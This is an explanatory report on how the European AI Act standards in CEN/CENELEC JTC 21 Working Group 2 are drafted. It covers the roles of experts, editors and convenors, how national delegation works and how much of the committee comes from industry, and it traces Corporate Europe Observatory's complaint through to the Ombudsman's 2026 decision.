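No national body appears to have published its vote or its full comments on EN 18286, prEN 18228 or ISO/IEC 42001. DIN's pages on the two WG2 drafts name the responsible committee and the comment deadline but do not give a German position. CEN and CENELEC send the report on a formal vote to their members and the Technical Board, and under their rules working documents should stay within the participating organisations. According to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, even the Commission department responsible for AI said in August 2025 that it did not directly receive WG2's agendas and minutes.

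Nor do the national editions reveal who supported a standard, since even members that voted against it normally have to publish it.

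## Who writes the Working Group 2 drafts

Individual experts had spent a year on the wording of EN 18286 before the national bodies first voted on it. National bodies choose most of the people who do this work, and what each person can decide depends on their role.

### Experts, editors and the people around them

| Role | Who appoints | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | A national body or an organisation with observer status | Proposes wording and objects to it, but decides nothing alone |
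| Project editor | Normally the working group or its parent committee | Words the draft and proposes an answer to each comment, subject to the group's agreement |
| Convenor | JTC 21, from its members' nominations | Judges whether a draft is ready to leave the group |
| Secretariat | The Technical Boards for JTC 21; a national body supports each working group | Runs procedure and timetable, with no say over content |
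| Commission observer | The Commission | Advises, but neither drafts nor votes |

Editors probably have the most influence over individual sentences, because the answer they propose to an enquiry comment normally stands unless someone challenges it. Most experts would challenge an answer on a clause that matters to their employer, but few have time to check every clause.

Under CEN rules, the convenor chairs the meetings and judges the quality of a draft and the level of consensus before passing it to JTC 21's chair and secretary. Consensus is not a count of votes, so the convenor has some discretion. Before accepting the work, the convenor should also check that the group has a suitable balance of expertise. The convenor's term can last up to six years, and JTC 21 can extend it by up to three years at a time.

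The secretariat cannot change a draft, but it can press people to finish one. In September 2025 it told EU governments that it had shortened administrative steps and was watching progress towards consensus unusually closely, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). It also asked national bodies to send only good comments that reflected a national consensus.

The European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. Five of them work in the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act's implementation. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and the way the standards fitted together. An editor may disregard such advice, but the Commission can then refuse to publish the standard's reference.

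This gives the observers more power than their title suggests. Hennessy and Mügge conclude in *European standardization in flux* (2026) that the Commission has intervened in AI standards to an exceptional degree by joining working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. They warn that such tactics could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation.

### Who leads WG2

*European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, May 2024) listed Emilia Tantar of Luxembourg and Ansgar Koene of the United Kingdom as the leaders of WG2. Hilding and Fischer both worked for Danish Standards, and Hilding was JTC 21's secretary. In February 2026 the European Commission wrote that SBS, the Annex III organisation for small firms, held the convenorship, but it did not name a person.

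The two accounts may describe the same convenor, because Hilding and Fischer identified people by country and the Commission named an organisation. An expert from Luxembourg can work on behalf of SBS. A convenor who started when JTC 21 began in June 2021 could also have served until 2027 without an extension. But neither source links Tantar to SBS, so she is confirmed as convenor only for 2024.

Only members can nominate a convenor, so at least one national body must have nominated the SBS candidate. The national bodies therefore controlled the appointment, but chose someone who did not come from any of them.

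StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* lists two Germans, Christian Grafenauer and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, as "convenor". Strictly, a convenor leads a whole working group, so they more likely lead only this project. StandICT.eu is an EU initiative that pays experts who need financial help to take part, so some of the funding for the draft comes from the EU rather than from employers or national bodies.

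### The drafting groups of October 2025

The Technical Boards wanted small drafting groups for six late drafts to save time. A few people can settle in an afternoon a paragraph that a large group would debate for weeks. But everyone else then has to react to a complete text, which makes it harder to change the structure.

WG2 did not need such a group for EN 18286, because that draft was nearly finished. On risk management, the other participants seem to have kept some influence, judging by the hundreds of reconsideration requests.

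The most visible change is in the conformity assessment draft. In December 2025, ETUC reported that the draft's editorial team had started again and hoped to have a draft that month and a public enquiry by February 2026. ETUC did not say whether this team was one of the Boards' drafting groups, though the timing would be consistent with that.

WG2 also set aside contributions for a catalogue of AI risks to finish the risk management standard sooner, and planned to take them up again in 2026. If this is the catalogue that French participants had described as French-led, France's experts started a project in WG2 but could not keep it in the first edition of the standard.

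### Does national delegation decide who writes?

A national standards body can nominate experts to Working Group 2 only from among those who come forward, and they need time, expertise and usually an employer who will pay. Around 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's plenary in November 2025, according to ETUC. At least 12 of the 34 countries with a vote therefore had nobody registered.

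Leadership posts were even more concentrated. The eight people whom Hilding and Fischer listed as leaders of JTC 21 and its working groups in 2024 came from Germany, France, Belgium, Denmark, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom. None came from southern or eastern Europe. Danish Standards ran the secretariats of JTC 21 and three working groups, although Denmark has little more than 1% of the population counted in a CEN ballot on a harmonised standard.

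JTC 21's secretariat told the Council of the EU that many of the experts who had joined were new to writing standards. They have to learn the procedure while more experienced colleagues are already using it. In late 2025, AFNOR was developing EU-funded training for JTC 21 members.

Multinational companies have an advantage because a company with offices in several countries can apply to several mirror committees, each of which could nominate one of the company's employees to WG2. The rule of one member per country does not prevent this. The European Commission confirmed in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that Microsoft, for example, takes an active part in the work. Microsoft also provided its Dublin office for a JTC 21 plenary in February 2024. The Commission saw no particular problem with this, since the Irish national body chose the venue and a university in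 Bath hosted the next meeting. Hosting a meeting is also weak evidence of influence over a draft.

A count of WG2 experts by employer would be far more useful, but the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, according to the European Commission. Five employees of one company, nominated by five countries, would look like five unconnected national experts on the platform. People at a meeting may know more, since the participants' list records employers, but the code of conduct restricts them from revealing other participants' identity or affiliation.

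### Two ways in for non-profits

Non-profit organisations can join a national delegation or take part through a European organisation. ETUC reported that representatives of SaferAI, which works on AI risks, attended the November 2025 plenary as part of their national delegations. Joining a delegation gives non-profits a voice in a country's vote, but they first have to persuade the companies and authorities on the same mirror committee.

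The Annex III organisations for consumers (ANEC), workers (ETUC) and small firms (SBS) attended without needing a mirror committee's support. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and ETUC in several, while ECOS, the environmental organisation, mostly just follows the work, according to the European Commission. Other participants include Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online.

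EU grants make much of this possible. The Commission pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 towards their running costs, and SBS has received €1.65 million for specific projects. These sums cover standardisation in every field, so the share for AI must be much smaller. The Commission found in its own evaluation that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for these organisations to take part. The organisations also complained that patchy participation at national level weakens their influence in Europe.

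### How many experts come from industry?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, identified 143 participants in JTC 21. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% (about 23 people) from academia and 9% (about 13) from civil society. In January 2025 the European Commission agreed that industry had a majority, but said that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, which means the campaigners had counted less than three-quarters of the committee.

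JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness then ran its own survey. SBS and ETUC had proposed the task group, which started inside WG2 in January 2023 and later moved to another working group. Its March 2025 questionnaire asked participants about their country, gender and interests, and about their experience and knowledge of the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

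The two findings may differ because Corporate Europe Observatory and the survey classified consultants differently. For example, if 40% of the experts worked for companies, 20% were self-employed consultants and 40% came from universities, authorities and civil society, Corporate Europe Observatory would group the consultants with the companies and find a 60% corporate majority. If those consultants described themselves as independent, the survey would find a 60% majority outside industry. Both counts would be correct, but neither would identify the consultants' clients.

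The survey's full results are on a platform that outsiders cannot use, and the Commission gave neither the number of replies nor a figure for each group. If company employees were less likely to answer, the survey would understate their share. The Commission's figure also covers all of JTC 21, so the figure for WG2 could be quite different. Even an exact headcount would not measure influence, because an editor who works on a draft every week counts the same as someone who rarely attends.

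### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. As the European Commission set it out, the argument has five premises:

1. Harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the principles of the rule of law apply to them.
2. These principles include openness and transparency.
3. The Commission plays a central role in the process and must therefore make sure that it respects the rule of law and democracy.
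4. The public has an overriding interest in knowing whom the experts work for, because their rules have legal effect and touch on fundamental rights.
5. A few large companies dominate AI standard-setting.

The campaigners concluded that the Commission should introduce rules like those for its own expert groups. They said it should publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

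The Commission accepts that harmonised standards are part of EU law, but only once the Official Journal has published their references. It argues that they have no legal effect before then, and that a 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on access to standards does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. On this reasoning, EN 18286 has been part of EU law since October 2026, but its drafting documents can stay confidential. But the Court took no position on documents from the drafting process, as the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

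In January 2025 the Commission denied being responsible for either the content of the standards or the way CEN and CENELEC produce them. When Anjinho opened her inquiry, she wrote in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that she found this hard to reconcile with recent case law. The Commission then accepted a duty to monitor the process in detail and to check the finished standards. It pointed out that CEN and CENELEC must report to it every six months, including on how they involve small firms and civil society. It still regards the two organisations' internal rules as their own affair.

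The Commission's answer on affiliations was weaker. It said that it held no documents showing whom the experts work for, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The second point makes sense for draft text, because CEN and CENELEC's members sell the finished standards, but it is much less convincing for a list of employers, which can't substitute for a standard. The Commission also has access to the committee's papers, because five officials from the responsible AI Office unit can open JTC 21's folders on the platform.

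The Commission cited the survey in response to the charge of corporate dominance. It added that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. These are good reasons to have many engineers from industry in WG2, but a few large companies could still supply too many of them, and only figures for individual companies would show whether they do.

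The Commission also rejected the expert-group rules as a model. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the same rule in JTC 21 would exclude companies that provide AI systems. That is a strong reason not to copy the rules in full, but a duty to name one's employer or client would exclude nobody. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how such a duty would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

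### The Ombudsman's decision

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it properly reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. She also noted its work to involve more of civil society.

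The European Ombudsman sided partly with the campaigners on transparency. She stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in applying EU law, including before a standard has legal effect. She encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make standards bodies more open, and suggested ways to do so. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

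The decision does not require anyone to publish a list of WG2's experts. The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and she has no authority over CEN, CENELEC or the national bodies, which hold the information. DIN or AFNOR could still publish the employers of the experts it nominates, if data protection law and the rules of CEN and CENELEC allow it.

### The October 2026 reform proposal

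The Commission has proposed a new Regulation on European Standardisation to replace the one from 2012, and it could impose measures that the Ombudsman can only suggest. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in October on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology.

For national bodies, the main change would be to the legal basis of their role in EU standards. The 2012 regulation requires them to make it easier for small firms to take part, and its 2022 amendment is the reason EEA votes are counted separately. Repeal would end both rules unless the new regulation carried them over. If it dropped the second, BSI and the other members outside the EEA could regain some of the influence they lost in 2022, depending on how CEN and CENELEC then changed their voting rules.

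Repealing the 2012 regulation would not by itself abolish mirror committees or give companies a vote, because the national delegation principle comes from CEN and CENELEC's own rules. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree on the new regulation, and the 2012 regulation applies until the new one takes effect.
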